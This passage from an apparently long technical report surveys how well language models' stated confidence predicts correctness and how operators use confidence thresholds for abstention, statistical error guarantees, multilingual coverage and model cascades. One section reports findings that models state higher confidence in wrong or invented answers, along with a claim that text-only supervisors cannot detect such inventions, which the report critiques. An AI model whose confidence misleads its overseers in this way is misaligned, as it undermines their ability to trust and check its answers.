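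On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. One likely reason is that a model can report much the same confidence on every benchmark. The five models got 71% to 90% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, so a model that always reported 90% confidence would look reasonably well calibrated there but very poorly calibrated on MMLU-Pro.

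The audit also found that, with one paraphrase of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence number for only 0.2% of its answers on a sentiment test, although it often gave one with other prompts. A system that filters by confidence needs a rule for answers without a number, and treating them as high confidence would let them through unchecked.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* measured how closely stated confidence follows a model's internal signals in 30 open models on ten tasks. For the eight classification tasks, the internal signal was the token probability of the chosen answer. Averaging both signals over each combination of task, model and prompt gave a correlation of 0.48, but the question-by-question correlation averaged only 0.135. Stated confidence can therefore look informative in averages even when it is of little help in deciding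 which individual answers to trust.

A low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities doesn't prove that stated confidence is inaccurate, because token probabilities can also be wrong. But the study also compared stated confidence with correctness, and found an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 for instruction-trained models and 0.191 for base models, which have not had that training.

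### When wrong answers get the higher number

Models can also state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36 for the stated confidence of four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Ignoring ties, this means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the wrong one had the higher confidence 64% to 72% of the time.

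Their main test set has 200 questions. Half have known answers, with 80 about ordinary facts and 20 about true but unlikely ones, such as wombats' cube-shaped droppings. The other 100 have no valid answer, so the right response is to decline. These are split evenly among invented people and papers, invented historical events, made-up citations, and things nobody could know, such as future events. Stated confidence was highest for plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, moderate for real facts, and lower for unknowable matters.

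This result is easy to overstate. Half of the test consists of traps, and most users ask far fewer questions of that kind. The paper gives only the range of AUROCs, not results for individual models. It also leaves unclear what the figure measures. It describes the figure as a relation between confidence and accuracy, but its appendix calculates AUROC by separating answerable from unanswerable questions. If the confidence figure follows the same method, a confident, correct reply that a treaty never existed would count as evidence of inversion. There must have been many such replies, because the models handled 75.8% of all questions correctly. Even if they got every answerable question right, they also responded correctly to more than half of the unanswerable ones.

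Still, an inversion on questions about invented things is plausible, and five of six frontier models had flat or inverted confidence in the age-guessing test described earlier. But AUROCs were above 0.5 in most of the other tests described so far, so neither result shows that confidence is inverted in general.

Mason and Anand draw a much broader conclusion. They argue that no supervisor who sees only a model's text can reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible inventions, whatever the model's size or training. Their first proof uses a question such as what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and the honest response is to give its conclusion. In world B it doesn't exist, and the honest response is to decline. The model sees the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities for the two responses are the same in both. To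 be honest in both worlds with an error rate of at most ε, it would have to give the conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε and also decline with a probability of at least 1 − ε. It can't do both at once, so

2(1 − ε) ≤ 1, and therefore ε ≥ 0.5

The proof is correct, and Mason and Anand checked it by computer, but it doesn't support the broad conclusion. It shows that a model that can't tell the two worlds apart can't respond correctly in both. The model could still write that there is a 40% chance that the study exists, and its estimates could be perfectly calibrated over many such questions.

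If the proof did rule out useful confidence in text, it would also rule out the alternative Mason and Anand recommend. They propose that providers release token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. But the same model given the same question would have the same entropy in both worlds.

A second proof concerns training. If an answer is impractical to check, a supervisor gives it the same reward whether it is true or invented, so that reward can't teach the model the difference. This holds for the unchecked answer, but a trainer can check many other answers and reward accurate confidence on those, and what the model learns may carry over to the unchecked ones. The paper limits its claims to supervision after deployment and doesn't cover training on carefully checked data.

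The experiments also show that the text of an answer can help indicate whether the model invented it. Invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.63. The inverted confidence would score 0.64 to 0.72 on the same test if a supervisor reversed it, but reversing it would be harmful wherever confidence tracks accuracy. When a supervisor checked the 30% of answers that looked most suspicious by length and replaced any inventions, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 87.6%. Checking a random 30% would be expected to give about 83%. Selecting answers by entropy raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, but length gave much of the same benefit using only the text.

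### The newest frontier models

Most of these results come from small or older models. For larger and newer ones, the most useful independent source is the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. Models state their confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard reports their root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. Errors range from 20 to 57 percentage points among the nine top-ten entries with a calibration figure, and from 76 to 89 among the bottom ten.

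Part of that apparent progress may come from higher accuracy alone. Calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error. The top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39, so its mean confidence could be as high as 94%. The bottom entry has an accuracy of 2.7% and an error of 89, so its mean confidence could be as high as 92%. The two models may therefore express equal confidence. By contrast, the second entry has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20, so its mean confidence can't be above about 67%.

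On the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46, and GPT-5 Pro had 31.6% and 49. These are Scale AI's figures from February 2026, as reproduced in an encyclopedia article on the benchmark.

The benchmark probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted questions only if several frontier models of the time had failed them (or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance), and a model is likely to be overconfident on questions chosen because similar models got them wrong. Some of the official answers may also be incorrect, in which case a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the text-only chemistry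 and biology questions had incorrect official answers. The Center for AI Safety, which created the benchmark with Scale, released a cleaned-up version in September 2026.

A search found no measurements of how closely stated confidence matches accuracy for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, though their developers may have published some. The Scale Labs leaderboard lists an accuracy score for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry, but does not list its calibration error.

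*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, which calls Mythos 5.2 "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards. Experts who used Mythos 5.2 on research problems found that it overrated the originality of small changes to existing work. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns only judgments of novelty and the quoted passage gives no figures for stated confidence.

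Anthropic also reported that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, and there is no sign that it was better at choosing which questions to answer.

*Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* tested whether stated confidence adds anything to other signals that an operator can get from text alone, including an estimate of whether the right answer was among the candidates the system had generated and a measure of how closely the model's reasoning approached one candidate. The tests covered 18 combinations of benchmark and models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing the reasoning. The first signal added information of its own in all 18 combinations, the second in 16, and stated confidence in 6. In the other 12, stated confidence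 may still have been informative by itself, but it mostly repeated what the other signals already showed.

### What predicts a good signal

Difficulty has the best-supported effect on overconfidence. Its effect on discrimination is harder to measure, because AUROC also depends on how much difficulty varies within a test. *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows this with a simulation of 100,000 questions whose chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A method that reports each question's chance of success without looking at the answer gets an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. If the chances ranged only from 40% to 60%, the same method would have an AUROC of about 0.57. A high AUROC on a mixed benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well the signal would work on questions of similar difficulty.

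There is weaker evidence that stated confidence follows token probability more closely on easier tasks. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found this trend across its eight classification tasks, but it was statistically reliable only after the researchers left out one task, in which models had to choose the funniest misspelling of a name. The models often chose wrongly on that task, yet their stated confidence and token probabilities agreed unusually well. The researchers suggest that both may have followed how familiar the name looked.

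Apart from difficulty, a question's domain can change which signal an operator should trust. In Mason and Anand's tests, token entropy was a good guide to accuracy overall, but the relationship reversed for citations. Models produced invented references more fluently than real ones, because the standard format is easy to imitate and the details of a real paper are hard to recall. A signal that works for general questions can therefore fail in a legal or medical tool that has to cite sources. Calibration also differs between languages, and confidence may change when models debate instead of answering alone.

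The type of model is a less dependable guide. The reasoning models did well on LifeEval, and base models had lower ECE than instruction-trained ones in the 30-model comparison. But the base models' stated confidence scores were no more closely related to their token probabilities than those of instruction-trained models. The relation was closer in larger base models, though size didn't help among instruction-trained ones. Once the researchers accounted for how the confidence scores were distributed, a model's family, version and type explained comparatively little.

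An operator can check the distribution of scores without knowing any right answers. If nearly all scores are 90% or 95%, they can't separate good answers from bad ones. The scores need to vary from question to question, but round numbers alone aren't a problem. On LifeEval, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave multiples of 5% in 90% of its answers and still had an ECE of only 0.040. In the 30-model comparison, when scores were more widely spread, stated confidence was more closely related to token probability, but the differences between the two numbers were also larger. A wide spread may therefore help with ranking answers, but it doesn't make the scores accurate as probabilities.

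The prompt can improve or worsen this distribution. When the examples in a prompt all had the same confidence score, models tended to give similar scores to everything, and examples with slightly different scores worked better. Adding praise, criticism or irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence and weakened its relation to token probability. Telling models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

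## Answering only above a confidence threshold

Selective prediction is much older than language models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) credits C. K. Chow with formalizing the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970.

The model produces an answer, and the system then scores it with any confidence signal that tends to be higher for right answers. If the score passes the threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the user gets "I don't know", or the question goes to a person or another model.

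Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score separates right answers from wrong ones, also lowers selective risk. A risk-coverage curve shows by how much. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on. Suppose a model answers four questions and only its third most confident answer is wrong. The error rate is 0 at 25% and 50% coverage, 33% at 75% coverage and 25% at full coverage.

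The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) reduces the curve to one number, and lower is better:

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1

Here r(c) is the error rate when the system answers a share c of the questions. With four questions, the area is roughly the average of the four error rates, or 0.15. It would be 0.06 if the wrong answer had the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it had the highest. The area also depends on accuracy, because an uninformative confidence score gives a roughly flat curve at the model's overall error rate. A more accurate model therefore gets a smaller area even if its confidence is useless.

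Two systems are hard to compare if they answer different shares of the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first makes fewer errors, but the second might also reach 99% if it returned only its most confident 5%.

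Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal coverage. One was TruthRL, which trains a model to decide when to abstain. The original model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL abstained on, averaged over nine combinations of model and question set. A threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, did just as well, at 84.6%. A threshold on plain token probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate than the semantic-entropy threshold, but only because training had also improved its answers. So an operator with a good enough score loses little by keeping the decision to abstain outside the model, where the threshold is easy to change.

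### When an answer is worth the risk

The right threshold depends on how much an error costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention earns nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is four times the reward, t/(1 − t) = 4 and the threshold is 80%. At nine times, it is 90%.

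*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that benchmarks state this penalty and threshold in their instructions. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Most benchmarks score wrong answers and abstentions as zero, which sets the threshold t to 0 and makes any guess worth trying. Training models with such grading can create the same incentive.

Answering only above a confidence threshold works as intended only if the model's stated confidence matches its real chance of being right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 95% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 64 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 20, of which 8 are right. With a threshold of 90%, the system returns only the first 80 answers, so its coverage (the share of questions answered) is 80%. The model's stated confidence implies that 5% of these answers are wrong,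 but 16 of the 80 are wrong, so the selective risk (the error rate among returned answers) is 20%.

Suppose a model answers 80 questions with a stated confidence of 95% and gets 64 right. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses four, the expected gain based on its stated confidence is 80 × (0.95 − 4 × 0.05) = 60 points. The actual gain is 64 − 4 × 16 = 0, the same as abstaining on every question.

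| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Net gain implied by the model's confidence | Real net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 28% | 40 | −40 |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 99% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

Overconfidence does more damage as the penalty for errors grows. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right answer gains, the system would gain 40 points at the 90% threshold if the model's stated confidence were accurate, but it actually loses 80.

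Recalibration would show the operator that answers given with 95% confidence in this system are right 80% of the time, and those given with 60% confidence are right 40% of the time. That would prevent the loss when errors are serious, but no threshold could separate the 64 right answers from the 16 wrong ones, because all 80 have the same confidence.

### Scores that bunch on a few values

Real models often use only a few distinct confidence values, which leaves the operator few useful thresholds. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B used eight different values when it judged the sentiment of film reviews, and that more than half of its scores were exactly 95%. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have scores above 95% and another 55% have exactly 95%. Raising the threshold from 95% to 96% then cuts coverage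 from 75% to 20%, and no threshold gives a level in between. The operator could return a random half of the tied answers, but that wouldn't lower the error rate among them.

Bunching also makes it harder to compare methods. If a score has only a few levels, its risk-coverage curve has only a few real points, and researchers have to choose whether to connect them with straight lines or steps. The same study found that agreement among samples ranked as either the best method or the worst, depending on this choice. It recommends steps.

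The hybrid method described earlier, which weights the digits of a stated confidence by their token probabilities, breaks many of the ties. Suppose a model writes "95" for two answers. For the first, it had a 90% chance of writing "95" and a 10% chance of "85", so the weighted confidence is 94%. For the second, it had a 60% chance of "95" and a 40% chance of "75", which gives 87%. A threshold of 90% now keeps the first answer and withholds the second. The extra detail is useful only if it is related to correctness, and the method's small gain in accuracy suggests a weak relationship.

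### Asking the model to check its own answer

P(True), which asks the model in a second prompt whether its answer is correct, can also give a finer score. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this self-check with five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA contains questions that people may answer with common misconceptions. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token and then checked that choice.

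The largest gain came from Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 36.9% when answers were selected by average token probability and 27.1% when they were selected by the self-check. The table also includes summed token probability, which adds the log-probabilities without adjusting for length and needs no second prompt.

| Question set | Score for Qwen2.5-7B | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage | Coverage at 10% error |
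|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Summed token probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token probability | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Summed token probability | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

The self-check looks so good on ARC-Challenge partly because the first score, average token probability, was very weak. The model's error rate was 39.8% without any abstention, and filtering by that score barely lowered it. Summed token probability did better than the self-check at 80% coverage, but the comparison isn't exact because summing can also change which option the model chooses. Some of the difference may therefore come from better answers rather than a better filter. At stricter settings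 on ARC-Challenge, the self-check was the best of the three.

On TruthfulQA, the self-check helped Qwen2.5-7B only a little, and an operator who wanted a 10% error rate could have returned almost no answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the result depended on the wording of the self-check. AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.620 with one wording and 0.548 with another, compared with 0.611 for average token probability. For TinyLlama, AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so the self-check tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the self-check on both benchmarks.

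Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but miss a false belief that sounds right. That would explain the difference between the benchmarks, since a model that shares a misconception would probably approve it again when asked. But the benchmarks also differ in other ways, and the study doesn't test this explanation directly.

### Setting a threshold from known answers

An operator who wants to limit the error rate to 5% can run the model on questions with known answers, record each confidence score and whether the answer was right, and then choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. However, this method favours thresholds that did well by luck. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted thresholds this way in 51 languages, and the error rate on questions held back for testing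 was above 5% about half of the time.

A safer approach leaves a margin for luck. If the system would have accepted n of the known answers at some threshold, and k of those were wrong, the operator calculates an upper confidence bound on the true error rate and compares that with the limit. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use two such bounds. The Hoeffding bound is

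k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n))

where γ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is still at least γ. It equals the 1 − γ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

The Clopper–Pearson bound needs much less data than the Hoeffding bound when errors are rare. Suppose the error limit is 5%, γ is 10% and all the accepted answers are correct. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 45 correct answers in a row would be 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. So 45 answers are enough for the Clopper–Pearson bound, while the Hoeffding bound needs 461.

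The more thresholds an operator tries, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. A simple correction divides γ by the number of thresholds. With 50 thresholds, the operator then needs 122 accepted answers without an error instead of 45. The operator can avoid the division by starting with the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first one that fails.

Dong and Shinnou choose the threshold with the highest coverage among those whose bound is within the limit. They tested the method with semantic entropy as the score. Qwen2.5-7B got 21.2% of the questions wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. With a 5% limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound, the system answered 57% of the questions, and 4.3% of those answers were wrong on average. It answered 77% with a 10% limit and 97% with a 20% limit.

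Sometimes no threshold passes, and the method reports that the limit is unattainable. With the 5% limit, this happened for Vicuna-7B in all 100 random divisions of the data and for Vicuna-13B in 86. In the other 14, Vicuna-13B's average error rate on test questions was 5.5%, above the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the procedure will rarely return a threshold that breaks the limit. Returning no threshold counts as a success. If few attempts produce a threshold, a large share of those thresholds may have passed by chance.

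The experiments also used a looser procedure than the proof requires. It didn't correct for testing many thresholds, and the search continued after a threshold had failed. The measured error rates were still mostly within the limits, but the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results.

A related method, conformal risk control, can limit the chance that a question gets a wrong answer. It uses n questions with known answers and picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit, where k is the number of those questions that get wrong answers that pass the threshold. With 99 such questions and a 5% limit, the system may return at most 4 wrong answers to them. Terven and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the answers users see. A system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 5 of them wrong satisfies a 5% limit,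 although half its answers are wrong.

### When new questions differ from the old ones

All these guarantees assume that the known questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical properties. In practice, both sets have to come from the same mix of topics, difficulty and users, and the model and prompt have to stay the same.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested what happens when the mix of questions changes. They used token probability and Clopper–Pearson bounds to set thresholds on ARC-Challenge that should keep the error rate within 10% in 95% of trials. Even when the mix stayed the same, error rates on the test set exceeded that limit in 9% to 11% of trials. One likely reason is that the method tried 100 thresholds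 without correcting for the number of thresholds tried.

The researchers then set thresholds on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested them on sets in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for Gemma 3 4B. Most of these excesses were probably small, since the average error rate for Qwen3-4B was 9.9%. The test is partly circular because "hard" meant that the model had low confidence. But when another model's confidence defined difficulty, the error rate still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials.

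Changing the prompt did more damage. When Salem and colleagues kept the threshold but switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold for that prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

Changing the source of the questions can be even worse. Terven and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's P(True) score on some trivia questions from TriviaQA, then used it to filter answers to others from the same set. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the system answered 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of short factual questions, the same filter returned answers that were wrong 63.6% of the time, and abstaining on every question would have scored better. The true error rates were probably lower, because the automatic grader rejected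 some correct answers that didn't match the reference wording.

Terven and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model to predict which answers were right. On TriviaQA, this raised coverage to 30.9% and lowered the error rate to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, it lowered the error rate to 43.0%, which was still too high for answering to be worthwhile at those thresholds.

A mismatch between the questions used to set the threshold and those the system faces can also make it too cautious. In experiments by Salem and colleagues, Llama answered 70% of ARC-Challenge questions with a threshold set on that benchmark, but only 29% with one set on the harder MMLU-Pro. Qwen and Gemma answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold. Random errors in the right-or-wrong labels used to set the threshold have a similar effect. When the researchers flipped 10% of these labels, the share of questions Qwen answered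 fell from 85% to 9%.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions. When easy, medium and hard questions each had their own threshold, Qwen and Llama stayed within the error limit even when the mix of questions changed, but Gemma still exceeded it in 11% of trials. The system must be able to identify which group a new question belongs to, and the operator needs enough questions with known answers in every group. This approach can also greatly reduce coverage. A stricter version, designed to keep all groups within the limit at once, cut Qwen's coverage from 85% to 48%. Its error rate fell to 1.8%, far below the 10% allowed, so the system was withholding many answers it could have returned without exceeding the limit.

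### One threshold for many languages

Yao and colleagues tested how a single threshold affects speakers of different languages. They gave commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 voice assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The systems had to identify what the user wanted and returned a probability for each possible answer. With a threshold of 90%, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. For example, it correctly recognized a request for the time in all three languages, but its confidence was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic response.

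In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong. But the system withheld more right answers in some languages than in others. With gpt-6-luna, it withheld a right answer on 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of English ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) didn't show this gap, since every language's ECE was within 1.8 points of the English figure. A model that is less accurate in Swahili should also be less confident in it, so it can be well calibrated in both languages and still answer far fewer Swahili requests.

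Lower accuracy explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a system got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points depending on the system. When Yao and colleagues gave each language its own threshold, fitted to a 5% error rate, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points higher than the average for the other languages. Setting separate thresholds with a statistical guarantee also requires many labelled requests. With 300 per language, it was possible in 63% of cases for Microsoft's system, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

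*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and their confidence in those languages barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. Stated confidence did worse in both, at 0.54 and 0.71.

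Grimbly then calculated what share of questions a model could answer in an African language without exceeding its error rate in English. The average was 7.6%. It would have been 50.8% if confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall from 100%. Recalibrating each language separately reduced the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share stayed the same because this kind of recalibration doesn't change the order of the answers. Without recalibration, a threshold chosen for English would probably let through many more errors in the African languages, where the models were badly overconfident.

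It is unclear how much of the gap comes from weaker confidence signals rather than harder questions. When Grimbly compared the African-language results with only the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy matched, the AUROC gap almost vanished. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. Either way, an operator can't use the score to tell which answers to trust.

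Translating questions into English first helps. It raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 when Grimbly tested it on a slightly different set of eight models, all with fewer than 32 billion parameters. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it nearly closed the gap at the 90% threshold, and gpt-6-luna's coverage in Swahili rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English. The error rate among the Swahili requests it handled also rose, from 5.8% to 7.1%. With separate thresholds fitted to a 5% error rate, English still led by 7 to 14 points after translation.

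## Routing questions between models by confidence

A cascade defers low-confidence questions to a larger model and returns that model's answer, instead of leaving them unanswered. The small model answers every question first, so the operator pays for both models on each deferred question. As with abstention, the operator should choose the confidence threshold using questions with known answers.

Suppose a small model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. A large model would get 850 right, but it costs ten times as much per question. If the system sends a random 300 questions to the large model, the large model gets 255 of them right (85%) and the small model gets 490 of the other 700 right (70%), for a total of 745.

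Now suppose the system defers the 300 questions with the lowest confidence, and these include 200 of the small model's 300 errors. The small model gets 600 of the remaining 700 right. The deferred questions are harder than average, so suppose the large model solves only 60% of them, or 180. Together, the two models answer 780 questions correctly.

| Policy | Right answers | Cost (small-model calls = 1) |
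|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 700 | 1,000 |
| Defer 300 at random | 745 | 4,000 |
| Defer the 300 least confident | 780 | 4,000 |
| Large model only | 850 | 10,000 |

The other 100 errors had high confidence, so those questions never reach the large model, which would have answered most of them correctly. If the large model solves 180 of the deferred questions and 850 overall, it would get 670 of the other 700 right. It would miss only 30 of those 700, so it would fix at least 70 of the 100 confident errors.

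The total also depends on how many deferred questions the large model can solve. With an overall score of 850, it could solve anywhere from 150 to all 300, so the same confidence signal could produce a total anywhere from 750 to 900. At 750, a signal that catches two-thirds of the errors gains only five answers over random deferral.

### The gain from asking the large model

A confidence threshold defers the questions on which the small model is most doubtful, but these aren't always the ones where the large model helps most. Suppose the small model has a 20% chance of answering one question correctly and the large model has 25%. On a second question, the chances are 55% and 95%. A confidence threshold would defer the first question before the second, although the large model adds 5 percentage points on the first and 40 on the second. The operator needs to know the expected gain:

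gain = P(large model is right) − P(small model is right)

Deferring to the large model is worthwhile if the gain justifies the cost. If the operator wants at least one percentage point per unit of cost, a large-model call that costs 10 units has to add at least 10 points. Only the second question meets that threshold. For the first, abstaining may be better than asking either model.

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) extends this rule to longer cascades. With the best thresholds, the expected gain per unit of further cost is the same at every handover. If it weren't, the operator could get more right answers for the same money by deferring more questions at one handover and fewer at another.

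Bouchard also derives a formula for how much a two-model cascade gains over random deferral, averaged over all possible shares of deferred questions:

average gain = a_S(1 − a_S)(AUROC_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(AUROC_L − ½)

Here a_S and a_L are the accuracies of the small and large models. AUROC_S measures how well the small model's confidence predicts whether the small model is right, and AUROC_L how well that same confidence predicts whether the large model is right. With accuracies of 70% and 85%, an AUROC_S of 0.8 and an AUROC_L of 0.5, the average gain is 6.3 percentage points. If AUROC_L is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.5 points, because low confidence then mostly picks out questions that are hard for both models.

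Bouchard's experiments support predicting the gain directly. Two simple predictors used the same numerical representation of the question and answer. One learned to predict whether the current model was right, and the other the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. The second produced better cascades on four of five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and did about equally well on the fifth. On two benchmarks, however, a plain token-probability score did better than the second predictor.

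Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points across nine scores, none of which was stated confidence. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four benchmarks when confidence reflected only the current model's correctness and had an AUROC of 0.9. The benefit disappeared when confidence also reflected difficulty shared by all the models.

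### Testing whether a signal adds anything

A high AUROC for predicting the small model's errors can therefore be misleading. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) separately scored how well each signal predicted whether the small model is wrong, whether the large model is wrong, and whether deferring would turn a wrong answer into a right one. They also compared routing by each signal with random deferral at the same cost and with a router that always makes the right choice.

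Another test compared the signal with a simple measure of the question's difficulty. The main signal was a simplified form of semantic entropy, calculated from ten of the small model's answers. On synthetic arithmetic problems, it predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. A score based only on the number of digits and operations in the question had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. A short text-matching rule could therefore have made equally good routing decisions without calling any model.

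On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the signal added information beyond the difficulty score. It predicted the errors of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with an AUROC of 0.871. The difficulty score reached only 0.649, even though it used the number of calculation steps in the official solution, which a working system wouldn't have.

The signal was worse at predicting whether deferring to the large model would help, with an AUROC of 0.734. Difficulty was almost useless, at 0.522. Both models solve the easiest questions and fail the hardest, so the large model helps mainly on questions of medium difficulty. A router that defers the hardest questions first spends money on questions neither model can answer.

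The cascade still worked well on GSM8K. The small model got 37.2% of the questions right, and the 12-billion-parameter large model got 48.4%. Deferring 56% of the questions to the large model raised accuracy to 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random deferral at the same rate. The cascade beat the large model because it didn't defer some questions that only the small model got right. A perfect router would have reached 57.2%. Bouchard's formula gives an average gain of 5.2 points for this pair of models, which fits the gains of 2 to 9 points that Pishehvar and colleagues measured across most deferral rates.

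However, ten small-model answers plus a 56% chance of a large-model call cost 16.7 units per question, compared with 12 for sending every question to the large model. These figures assume that the large model is 12 times as expensive, based on its size. With five samples, one version of the cascade cost 9.8 units and still got 50.8% of questions right. Stated confidence avoids most of the expense of repeated sampling because the small model can give it along with its answer.

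Sometimes even a perfect router would help little. On the arithmetic problems, it would have beaten the large model by only 2.1 points. In a small trial on PopQA, whose questions are often about obscure facts, the large model got only 28% right, and the small model correctly answered none of the questions that the large model missed. Most errors came from facts that neither model had learned, so looking up the information would help more than asking a larger model. An operator can check for both problems by running the two models on a sample of questions before building a router.

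### Stated confidence as the routing signal

In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) tested cascades that use stated confidence. The models read conversations between students and an AI tutor and decided whether each student had met a criterion for understanding a maths problem. Human experts had already judged all 2,100 cases. Each small model gave a brief reason, then a verdict, then a confidence from 0 to 100, all in one call. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

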